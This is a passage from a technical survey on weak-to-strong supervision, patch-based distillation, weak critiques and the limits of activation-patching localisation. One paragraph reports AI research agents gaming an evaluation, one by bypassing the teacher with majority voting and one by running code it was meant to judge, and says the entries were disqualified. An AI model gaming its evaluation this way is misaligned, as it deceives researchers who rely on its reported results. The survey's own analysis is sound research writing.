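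Some of the other reported figures are hard to interpret. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so accuracy with one answer per problem must be a multiple of about 3.3%, but the reported accuracy is 24.6%. Averaging over varied attempts couldLead to such a figure, but Wu and colleagues say they used greedy decoding throughout, which would rule that out. They also report two different MATH scores for Llama-3.1-70B with five worked examples, 60.8% and 72.8%. The Qwen results on the two large test sets are a safer basis for conclusions.

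### Predicting an error and exposing one

A high correlation between failure profiles means two models make similar kinds of mistakes about equally often, though possibly on different problems. The profile can suggest that a large Qwen model tends to overcount, but it can't show that overcounting caused a particular wrong answer, or at which step the error occurred.

The similarity that makes such predictions possible can also make an error harder to locate. Suppose a small model always forgets to subtract the overlap in the counting problem, just as the target model did in its failed solution. Its success rate is then zero both before and after step 4, so the step has no advantage or disadvantage. A small model that usually remembers the overlap but seldom changes a written plan would show a clear fall in its success rate at step 4, even if it were weaker than the target on most other problems.

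Too large a difference between the two models causes false alarms. The second model's success rate may fall from 0.5 to 0.1 at a correct step if the target model has switched to a method that the second model doesn't know. One check is to have the second model continue a correct solution that uses the same method. If its success rate falls there too, the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar method and not from an error.

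Evidence is mixed on how different the weaker model should be from the stronger one. In the Gemma experiments, the 9B model improved the 27B model's search, though both came from the same family. Wang and colleagues used a weaker model from another family, and their training method produced no average gain when the target model wrote its own patches instead. When errors were used as warnings, those from another family helped less than those from the same family. Critiques of Llama's errors raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH to 82.3%, a gain about half as large as the one from critiques of small Qwen models' errors.

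An investigator can test a candidate second model before relying on it. Setlur and colleagues say the two terms in their bound are easy to compute for a given pair of models, though they know of no automatic way to design a good second model. The investigator can sample continuations from both models after several alternative steps to see whether the candidate's success rates vary between steps and how often it disagrees with the target. To decide which model is right when they disagree, the investigator needs steps whose correctness is already known, such as PRM800K's labelled steps or deliberately planted errors.

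## How does this differ from training on a weaker model's labels?

So far, investigators have used the weaker model to examine a stronger one. Researchers more often use a weaker model as a teacher, which labels examples for the stronger model to train on. Each label applies to a whole example. If the teacher labels the counting problem "60", the stronger model can learn that 70 was wrong, but not that the error began at step 4. The two approaches also treat the weaker model's mistakes very differently, as training on the patches from Wang and colleagues' repair test shows.

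### Learning from weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. It uses a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor.

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its answers are the weak labels.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
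3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best result it could reach. They call this result the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

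A student can outperform its supervisor because it already learned a great deal in earlier training, so the labels may only need to convey which task it should do. Burns and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-4 family. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

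Results on the language tasks improved a lot when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, although it slightly lowered results for smaller students. In follow-up experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a version of this method was the only one tested that showed possible signs of helping consistently.

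### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Suppose the supervisor always forgets to subtract the overlap when counting the items in two overlapping groups. A student can fit all of the supervisor's labels by learning to just add the two counts. If the supervisor's mistakes were scattered, no simple rule would reproduce them, and the student might do better by learning the correct method.

Burns and colleagues looked for copied mistakes by measuring how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. In their basic experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students must have copied some mistakes. For example, suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct labels and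 60% of its wrong ones. The student is then right 78.5% of the time, better than its supervisor, but agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time.

A student much larger than its supervisor often became more accurate early in training, then less accurate as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives theoretical reasons to avoid training for too long. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

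Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes a student inherits when its predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the simplest case, its squared error is

$$\text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{shared}}$$

where $A$ is the error it would make with perfect labels and $E_{\text{shared}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student is able to reproduce. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. This could happen if $A$ were 1 and the student could reproduce 2 of the 5 in the first case and all 5 in the second, which would make it worse than its supervisors. The accuracy of the supervisor is therefore not enough to predict the result.

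They also construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, where only the true answers differ. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Telling them apart requires at least a few correct labels, because more unlabelled data would look the same in both. The theory doesn't cover ordinary training of language models, which isn't linear in the labels.

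Researchers have several explanations for why students don't copy everything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, constraints that keep the student simple, and stopping early. It then studies a linear student without these advantages and points to the number of weakly labelled examples as another factor. A result by Charikar and colleagues, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on, has the form

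$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon)$$

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the labels and $\varepsilon$ is a correction term. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a student that fits the labels less closely is guaranteed a larger gain. The result usually assumes that the student is able to represent the right answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) objects that this kind of theory typically doesn't guarantee that practical training methods will achieve the gain.

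Systematic mistakes are a particular concern because real data often contains misleading patterns, such as a link between the right answer and the equipment that recorded the example. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses when training on weak labels fails because of such patterns and proposes a remedy.

### Weak labels in 2025 and 2026

A weaker model can also supply whole solutions as training material. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models (the students) on reasoning text by smaller models from the same family (the teachers). The table gives average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks. The last three columns show the student's accuracy after training on all of the teacher's solutions, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with a wrong one.

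| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | All | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 30.9 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Even training on solutions with wrong answers raised the students' scores by 13 to 17 points. The students probably learned to write out long reasoning, which these teachers had already learned through reinforcement learning. That also explains why every teacher scored at least as high as its student did before training. The teachers were smaller, but on average they were not weaker in the sense used here. Training on only the correct solutions worked best, but selecting them requires the true answers.

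Other researchers try to keep only the reliable labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects subsets of weak labels for training models that grade reasoning steps in biology. In *SwS* (2025), a generally weaker teacher supplies reference answers for reinforcement learning, and a filter removes problems on which student and teacher consistently disagree. The student still improved, but disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong, so the filter may also remove problems on which the teacher could have corrected the student's persistent mistake.

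Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a much higher PGR than earlier methods, using Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and a chat model with half a billion parameters as the teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for a combined 800 hours, reached 0.97. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which had been used to develop it. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

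When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had also received a PGR score for every idea they submitted, which is calculated using correct labels. The student never trained on those labels, but they helped to select the method. Some agents exploited the setup more directly. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified both entries.

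### Turning patches into a training target

Wang and colleagues use the successful and failed patches from their repair test as training material, in a method they call Woodpecker Distillation. They train the target model to change its own predictions in the way that successful patches do. Training on the text of the successful patches would instead teach it to write like Gemma, the weaker model.

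For each patch, the program feeds a frozen copy of the target model the problem, the prefix, the patch and then the target model's original continuation, token by token. At each position, it records the copy's probability for every possible next token. This gives three distributions.

- $p_0$ comes from running the copy without a patch.
- $p_+$ is the average over patches that led to a right answer.
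- $p_-$ is the average over patches that led to a wrong answer.

The score of a token $v$ is

$$r(v) = \log p_+(v) - \log p_-(v)$$

which is positive if the token is more likely after successful patches than after failed ones. The program limits the score to between −4 and 4. It then looks for a new distribution $q$ that favours tokens with high scores but stays close to the model's original predictions:

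$$\max_q \; \sum_v q(v)\,r(v) - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p_0(v)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $p_0$ and grows as they move apart. A larger $\eta$ makes moving away cheaper. To keep the probabilities adding up to 1, add a term with a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(v)$ to zero gives

$$r(v) - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{q(v)}{p_0(v)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

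so $\log q(v)$ equals $\log p_0(v) + \eta\, r(v)$ plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The target is therefore

$$q(v) = \frac{p_0(v)\,e^{\eta r(v)}}{\sum_{u} p_0(u)\,e^{\eta r(u)}}$$

Wang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2, which multiplies each original probability by the square of $p_+/p_-$. Suppose the counting solution has just reached "Now I add the two counts", and only three words could come next.

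| Next word | $p_0$ | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $(p_+/p_-)^2$ | $p_0$ × square | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.196 | 0.09 |
| "But" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.875 | 0.86 |
| "The" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.05 |

Dividing the sixth column by its total, 2.171, gives the target. This target goes well beyond imitation, because it gives "But" a probability of 86%, while the model writes "But" only half the time even after successful patches.

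The limit on the score still allows very large changes. A score of 4 gives a multiplier of $e^8$, or about 3,000, which could raise a token's probability from 0.001 to about 0.75 if the other tokens had scores near zero.

At most positions, successful and failed patches probably lead to similar predictions, so the program gives each position a weight based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $m$ as the average of $p_+$ and $p_-$, this is

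$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_-\,\|\,m)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight is JS divided by 0.002, up to a maximum of 1. In the table JS is about 0.054, so the position gets full weight. If "So" had a probability of 0.61 after successful patches and 0.59 after failed ones, with "But" making up the difference, the weight would be about one eighth.

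A gap of about 6 percentage points would be enough for full weight in that case, and chance alone can produce a gap that large. If the probability of "So" varies between patches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and eight patches succeed and eight fail, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large divergence can be noise when there are few patches, and call the weight a heuristic.

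The trainable copy of the target model then learns to predict $q$ at each weighted position from only the problem and its own original text, without any patch. It therefore doesn't need a weaker model after training.

The training set had 3,756 mathematics problems. The target model had solved 2,956 of them between one and seven times in eight attempts, and had never solved the other 800. The program keeps a position if at least one patch succeeds there and at least one fails, even if the original solution was right. The method therefore learns which patches ruin a correct solution as well as which ones repair a wrong one.

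### How much the training helped

The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding on 1,763 test problems. The counts were calculated from the scores on the five separate benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 941 |
| On the model's own correct solutions | 53.8% | 951 |
| Woodpecker, patches from Gemma | 54.8% | 966 |
| The same with another random seed | 54.7% | 965 |
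| Woodpecker, patches from Mistral | 54.6% | 963 |
| Woodpecker, patches from the target model | 53.4% | 942 |
| Woodpecker without the Jensen–Shannon weight | 53.0% | 935 |
| Woodpecker without failed patches | 22.1% | 390 |

(The separate scores in the second row imply an average of 53.9%, slightly higher than the reported figure.)

The main gain is 25 problems. Wang and colleagues emphasise the two AIME benchmarks, where accuracy rose by 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points, but each benchmark has only 30 problems, so these are gains of three and four problems. The olympiad benchmark contributed another 12 and Omni-Hard only two, although most of the additional repairs in the earlier test came from Omni-Hard. The problems that patches could repair may therefore be largely different from those on which training improved results.

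Like the 16 additional repairs, the gain of 25 is a net figure, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many problems changed in each direction. If the outcome changed on 60 problems in total, the standard error would be about 8 and the gain would be convincing, but with 200 changes the standard error would be about 14 and the gain could more easily be due to chance. A small change in a model's weights can alter many long solutions, so 200 changes are possible.

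The two other Woodpecker runs with patches from a second model also solved 22 to 24 more problems than the untrained model, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation. But all three runs used the same test problems and were compared with the same single result for the untrained model, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

The evidence for using a second model is that Gemma's patches led to 24 more solved problems than the target model's own patches, though only one run with the model's own patches was reported. Gemma's patches may have been more varied or contained different ideas, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The advantage over training on the target model's own correct solutions, which uses the same verifier and sampling budget but no second model, is about 15 problems.

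Wang and colleagues also claim that imitating the patches, or the full solutions that follow them, works much less well than their method. This is plausible, since a patch is a dozen words by a weaker model, but the paper provides no evidence for it. They report no numbers for either kind of imitation. They say in the abstract that their method outperforms direct imitation, but the only other training method in their results uses solutions that the target model wrote without patches.

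Training without failed patches made the model far worse than no training at all, but this may be due more to an unsuitable formula than to the loss of information from failures. Wang and colleagues don't give the formula they used for this version. Both kinds of patch come with the same instructions, so the instructions' effects on the predictions roughly cancel when the program divides $p_+$ by $p_-$. Without $p_-$, the target may include these effects.

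### Comments on a finished answer

A weaker model can also comment on a stronger model's finished answer without supplying its own answer or interrupting the reasoning. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the stronger model answer a question, the weaker model write a critique, and the stronger model revise its answer. The critique may just point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking. They argue that writing such a critique is easier than solving the problem or judging whether the answer is right.

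They first tested this without any training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one attempt and pass@16 for sixteen.

| Test and models | One attempt | One, revised | Sixteen | Sixteen, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond), Phi-4 14B and 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), Phi-4 14B and 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen3 8B and 1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

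The AIME gain is two problems out of 60 in both cases. The IFEval gain is much larger, but it may come partly from the chance to revise. The experiment doesn't test the stronger model revising its answer without a critique, or with a critique it wrote itself.

Deliberately bad critiques provide a partial check. Jin and colleagues selected critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and used one to revise all of the model's attempts at that question. On the science questions, pass@16 fell to 83.3%, about the same as without revision. On IFEval it was 88.0%, 10 points higher than without revision. Much of the IFEval gain therefore doesn't depend on a good critique, and rereading the instructions may be enough to produce it.

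The one-attempt IFEval results are also a reason for caution. With one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst critiques should give the same score, but Jin and colleagues report 73.8%, 71.3% and 68.3%. Unless they selected critiques differently from how they describe, these differences must come from random variation in the revisions.

They then trained the stronger model to work without the critic. As in Woodpecker Distillation, one copy of the model is given the weaker model's text, and a second copy is trained to match the first's predictions without that text. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique met a rubric for relevance and usefulness.

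On IFEval, average accuracy over eight samples rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and nearly all of that gain remained at the last measurement. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth round of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The paper reports the best round for each measure, which exaggerates the gain because the same test questions are used to choose the round and to measure its accuracy. Its training tables include no model trained on the critic's own answers, so they don't show that critiques work better than weak labels.

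This training used only critiques that passed the filter, and the model didn't collapse, so failed suggestions are not always necessary. They may matter in Woodpecker Distillation because its target exaggerates the difference between success and failure, whereas the critic method copies the predictions of a model that has read a good critique.

### Who catches the weaker model's mistakes

| | Weak labels | Weak critics | Woodpecker Distillation |
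|---|---|---|---|
| What the weaker model supplies | An answer, score or preference | A comment on a finished answer | A few words in the middle of a solution |
| Who judges it | In the basic method, nobody | A check of the revised answer, and a rubric | A check of the final answer |
| What its mistakes do | They become training targets | The filter removes those that lead to a wrong answer | They show what to avoid |
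| What the stronger model learns | To predict the label | To answer as if it had read the critique | To favour words that are likelier after successful patches |

The table seems to favour interventions, but their tolerance for failure comes from the verifier, which already has the right answer. If only one of sixteen patches works, the program still has something to compare, whereas labels that were wrong fifteen times out of sixteen would be very poor training data.

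The training target depends heavily on the verifier. If the weaker model judged the patches in the counting example and took 70 as the correct answer, it would count the patches that lead to 60 as failures and those that lead to 70 as successes. This would swap $p_+$ and $p_-$ and change the target from (0.09, 0.86, 0.05) to about (0.93, 0.02, 0.05). Training would then teach the model to write "So" and go on to leave out the overlap, just as a wrong label would.

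Random errors in the verdicts do less damage. If the verifier misjudged a quarter of the outcomes at random, with equal numbers of successes and failures, the distributions would move closer together. The target would become about (0.30, 0.62, 0.09), which is weaker but still in the right direction. Weak labels behave similarly, because a student model can often learn the right answers despite scattered errors but learns consistent errors too. Interventions move the problem of consistent errors from the weaker model's suggestions to the verdicts on the results.

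Burns and colleagues designed weak-label training for tasks that nobody can label reliably. They used correct labels to train the supervisor, measure the student's performance ceiling and compare methods, but the student learned without them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is best suited to tasks with reliable automatic verification. Jin and colleagues present critiques as a solution for tasks without reliable labels, but their training filter also requires checking whether the revised answer is correct. Only their training-free method, in which the model revises its answer once and nobody checks the result, avoids this requirement.

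Someone who has a verifier doesn't need the weaker model's labels to know which answers are right. The useful comparison is then with other ways to use the verifier, such as reinforcement learning on the target model's own attempts, which Wang and colleagues don't test. They also don't train the target model on Gemma's answers, so they don't directly compare patches with weak labels.

Such a comparison could use the same target model and problems three times: with Gemma's answers as labels, with patches judged by a verifier, and with patches judged without access to the right answer. In the last version, patches could be judged by whether they lead to the most common answer among the target model's own continuations, a shortcut that one of Anthropic's agents discovered. This would work on problems the model usually gets right. On the counting problem, if most continuations ended in 70, the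 vote would reject the patches that lead to 60.

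## Does a successful repair show where the failure began?

A verifier can confirm that a repair worked, but finding out where the failure began takes a further argument. It usually runs like this:

1. Changing the computation at site S corrects the output.
2. Therefore S matters to the output.
3. Therefore the failure began at S.

The second step follows from the first, at least for the inputs and kind of change the experimenter tried, but the third doesn't follow from the second.

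### One fault and four repairs

Suppose a program should compute $y = c(a + b)$. With $a = 5$, $b = 3$ and $c = 2$, the correct output is 16. A fault in the part that computes $a$ always makes $a$ too low by 2, so the program outputs 12. The table shows four possible repairs and how each one works on a second input.

| Change | Output (should be 16) | Output when b = 9 (should be 28) |
|---|---|---|
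| None | 12 | 24 |
| Raise a by 2 | 16 | 28 |
| Raise b by 2 | 16 | 28 |
| Raise the sum a + b by 2 | 16 | 28 |
| Raise c from 2 to 8/3 | 16 | 32 |

All four changes repair the first output, although only $a$ was wrong to begin with. The second input rules out $c$. No further input would rule out $b$ or the sum, because the output depends only on $a + b$. If another part of the program also used $b$, raising $b$ would make that part's result wrong, so side effects can sometimes show that a repair is in the wrong place.

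The sum was wrong, at 6 instead of 8, but the error came from $a$. Activation patching often finds places like this. Sun and colleagues note that it identifies where a signal takes effect, including places that only restore the signal, pass it on or combine it with others.

To get from step 2 to step 3, we must also assume that the value at S was wrong in the failed run and that everything S received was right. The first assumption is false for $b$, which had the right value, and the second is false for the sum, which received a wrong input. A repair experiment tests neither assumption, and an investigator has no rules for checking them in hidden states.

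A reader can check both premises in written reasoning, but a step that meets them may still not have caused the failure. For example, the miscount in step 2 of the counting solution meets both, but step 3 corrected it. A repair can therefore provide evidence that an error mattered, which reading can't. Step 4, "Now I add the two counts", is harder to judge because it contains no false statement, so the first premise has nothing to apply to. When a failure consists of leaving something out, it may have no exact starting point.

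Programmers have the same problem with ordinary code. *MemRepair* (2026) describes a system that often fixes security flaws without changing the same files as the human fix. Sometimes the only difference is that the human also changed files that had no effect on the flaw. In other cases, people repaired a low-level function, while the system blocked the bad input before it reached that function. In one program, an invalid object created in one file caused a crash only after reaching another.

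### Edits that work in random places

Researchers have often tested a localisation by editing the network at the suggested place and checking that its behaviour changed as expected. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, objected that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the change in behaviour requires an edit at that place, or whether another place would be better. They used the layer-by-layer method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed for locating facts. As far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that edits could work better outside the places that such a method suggests.

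Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took the objection further using Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. They used linear probes to find the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. They first tried a simple edit, which pushes each head's output from its average on false answers towards its average on true ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model's answers more truthful, and the same edit worked much less well on sets of 16 random heads (16 draws, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

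They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. At the chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as the same training applied to every head. But trained edits at the random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five matched the result of training every head, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If those 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's heads would each match that result (95% interval roughly 70 to 430), and it makes little sense to say that truthfulness is located in each of them.

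A trained edit, however, learns from the right answers, so it can introduce behaviour that the head never produced. A patch from one of the model's own runs has less freedom to do this, so the result is strongest as evidence against localisation claims based on trained edits. The result also covers only one model and one behaviour.

### When noise repairs as much as the right activation

Patches from the model's own runs can mislead for another reason. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) tested whether a repair depends on where the patch comes from.

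The experiments used school mathematics problems from GSM8K that a model solved correctly until Tai added misleading text to the prompt. The patch replaced one hidden state at one layer as the model began its response. The replacement usually came from a clean run, in which the model read the same problem without the misleading text. Tai used clean patches to choose the layer, then kept it fixed while trying three other sources: random noise with a similar spread, zeros, and the clean run's hidden state from a different layer. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each type of patch repaired.

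| Model and misleading text | Problems | Clean | Noise | Zeros | Other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, puzzle | 100 | 45 | 42 | 31 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, puzzle | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, worked examples | 100 | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, worked examples | 22 | 45 | 36 to 50 | 41 | 14 |

Noise can't contain the answer to an arithmetic problem, so when inserting it repairs a wrong answer, the model must have worked out the correct one from the prompt after the patch disturbed the start of its response. In the two puzzle rows, the clean state repaired about as many answers as noise did, so there is no sign that its content mattered. Zeros repaired fewer, so the size of the inserted values may have mattered. The confidence intervals still include an advantage of 11 or 12 percentage points for the clean state over noise, so its content could have had a modest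 effect.

The clean state had a clear advantage over noise only for Llama with misleading worked examples, where the gap was 18 points (interval 8 to 28). Even in that case, noise repaired about three quarters as many answers as the clean state did. Tai ran that comparison with only one random seed and calls the result a candidate.

In a smaller test on Qwen with the puzzle text, the same stored state from one problem repaired 17 of 31 failures. Each problem's own clean state repaired 19, noise repaired 12 and zeros repaired 5. So a repair can do better than noise without depending on information about the specific problem.

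Measuring repair on the same problems used to choose the layer also inflated the results. For Qwen with the puzzle text, the chosen layer repaired 60% of the 30 problems that Tai used to choose it, but only 47% of 100 problems in a rerun with the layer fixed. When Tai split the original problems into random halves, the same layer was best in both halves in 33% of splits for Qwen with the puzzle text, 49% for Llama with the puzzle text, and 0% for Llama with worked examples. Groups of layers were much more consistent, so the evidence supports a region of the network more than any particular layer.

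### A repair confined to a third of the layers

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a much larger repair that still doesn't show where the failure began. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make small edits to records, such as changing a name or a total. Each skill is a block of 20 learned vectors that goes into the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. A skill made its edit 99.5% of the time when used alone, but only 9.7% of the time when another skill came before it in the prompt.

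To repair this, the researchers stopped all later tokens in the prompt and answer from attending to the first skill's block. The second skill's rate rose by 89.3 points to 99.0%. They then repeated the intervention in only a third of the layers at a time.

| Layers with blocked attention | Gain for the second skill |
|---|---|
| All | 89.3 points |
| First third | 43.7 points |
| Middle third | 4.3 points |
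| Last third | 0.5 points |

An effect counted as localised only if it reached at least half the full gain in one third of the layers and less than a quarter in each of the other thirds. Half of the full 89.3-point gain is about 44.7, so the first third fell short by one point and the researchers classified the effect as distributed. That classification is fragile because they give no confidence intervals for these gains, and nine of the 18 combinations of skill and training run met the rule individually. The three separate gains add up to only 48.5 points. The other 41 or so appeared only when the researchers blocked more than one third at once, perhaps because later layers can still read from the first skill what the early layers couldn't.

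Whichever label is right, it describes the intervention. The researchers say these results show where the intervention works, but not where the original loss begins. Blocking all access to the first skill has the same effect as running the second skill alone, 20 positions further along. The second skill already made its edit 98.8% of the time when run alone in that position, so the repair mostly confirms that it works when the first skill is absent. Blocking the first skill also eliminated that skill's edit, so the model still didn't do both things the prompt asked for.

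Another set of experiments used skills that rearrange or change strings of digits. Copying in hidden states from working runs raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases on three smaller models. But in 12 of those 19, the answer in the working run was enough to determine the right answer, so the copied states may simply have supplied the result. The researchers also looked for one site per model that would work for every pair of skills. By a different measure, that site did better than all the controls in only 7 of 39 cases.

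These failures may have no single faulty part, because two blocks that each work can fail when used together. In two small Qwen models, the researchers retrained digit skills alongside particular partner skills, and the pairs' median success rate reached 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced each partner with a separately trained block for the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% by itself, but the pairs' success rate fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

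### Backup parts and counterweights

Removing a part of the network can cause the opposite mistake, making an important part look unimportant. Suppose one head adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a second head adds 3 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1, and removing the second changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023.

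*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the compensation in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the right answer's lead. Of that, 0.51 came from heads and MLP blocks that increased their support for the answer. Some of the remainder came from heads that normally push against the answer but did so less after the removal.

Removing one head at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backups in GPT-2 Small on the name task, in which three main heads copy the right name. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from the rest (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

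A backup may not switch on at all, according to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral one (0) to the value it would have for the opposite verdict (−1). They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

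$$E = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose $E_0$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3. The part contributes −2 in a normal run, 1 when the core signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. It follows the same rule in all three runs, but an experimenter who compares only the first two sees it go from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and may wrongly conclude that a backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight.

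Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. The researchers had selected parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere in a model. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name task were also counterweights.

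A counterweight can look like a fault because removing it can repair a failure that began elsewhere. Suppose the core adds 4 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 2, leaving a lead of 2. A fault elsewhere then subtracts 3, which makes the lead −1 and the answer wrong. Removing the counterweight raises the lead to 1 and repairs the answer, even though the counterweight also subtracts 2 in every successful run. Measuring its contribution in successful runs as well would show that the failure didn't begin there.

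### How defenders of causal localisation reply

Researchers who defend causal methods accept many of these objections, but conclude that localisation claims need to be narrower and the experiments better. Joshi and colleagues argue that if removing a circuit changes a behaviour, this shows the effect of the removal on the prompts tested, but does not yet establish a unique location. They recommend stating which other explanations would fit the same results. Someone who makes a model refuse a request by changing one layer can claim that changes there affect refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism.

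Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that debugging requires claims that an experiment could prove wrong. Many proposed features do not meet this standard because changing them affects several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than changing some other feature. A claim fit for debugging would name a stable part of the model, predict the effect of changing it, and specify in advance what would count as failure.

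They also describe a case where diagnosis works. Some medical image models first predict expert-defined concepts and then base their output on those concepts. In work by Koh and colleagues on knee X-rays, experts corrected the predicted concepts and the final predictions improved significantly. An expert can check these intermediate values against the X-ray, as the first missing premise requires. However, experts have to define the concepts first, and the concepts seldom carry over to other tasks.

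In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how a precise prediction can expose a localisation that is only partly right. They trained GPT-2 Small to output "true" if conditions 1 and 2 both held or if condition 3 held. They then tested whether a certain hidden state already contained the final answer. If it did, copying that state from one input to another should make the model give the first input's answer. This worked for about 78% of pairs, so the hypothesis was only partly right, though the figure might look like a good result for an imperfect method.

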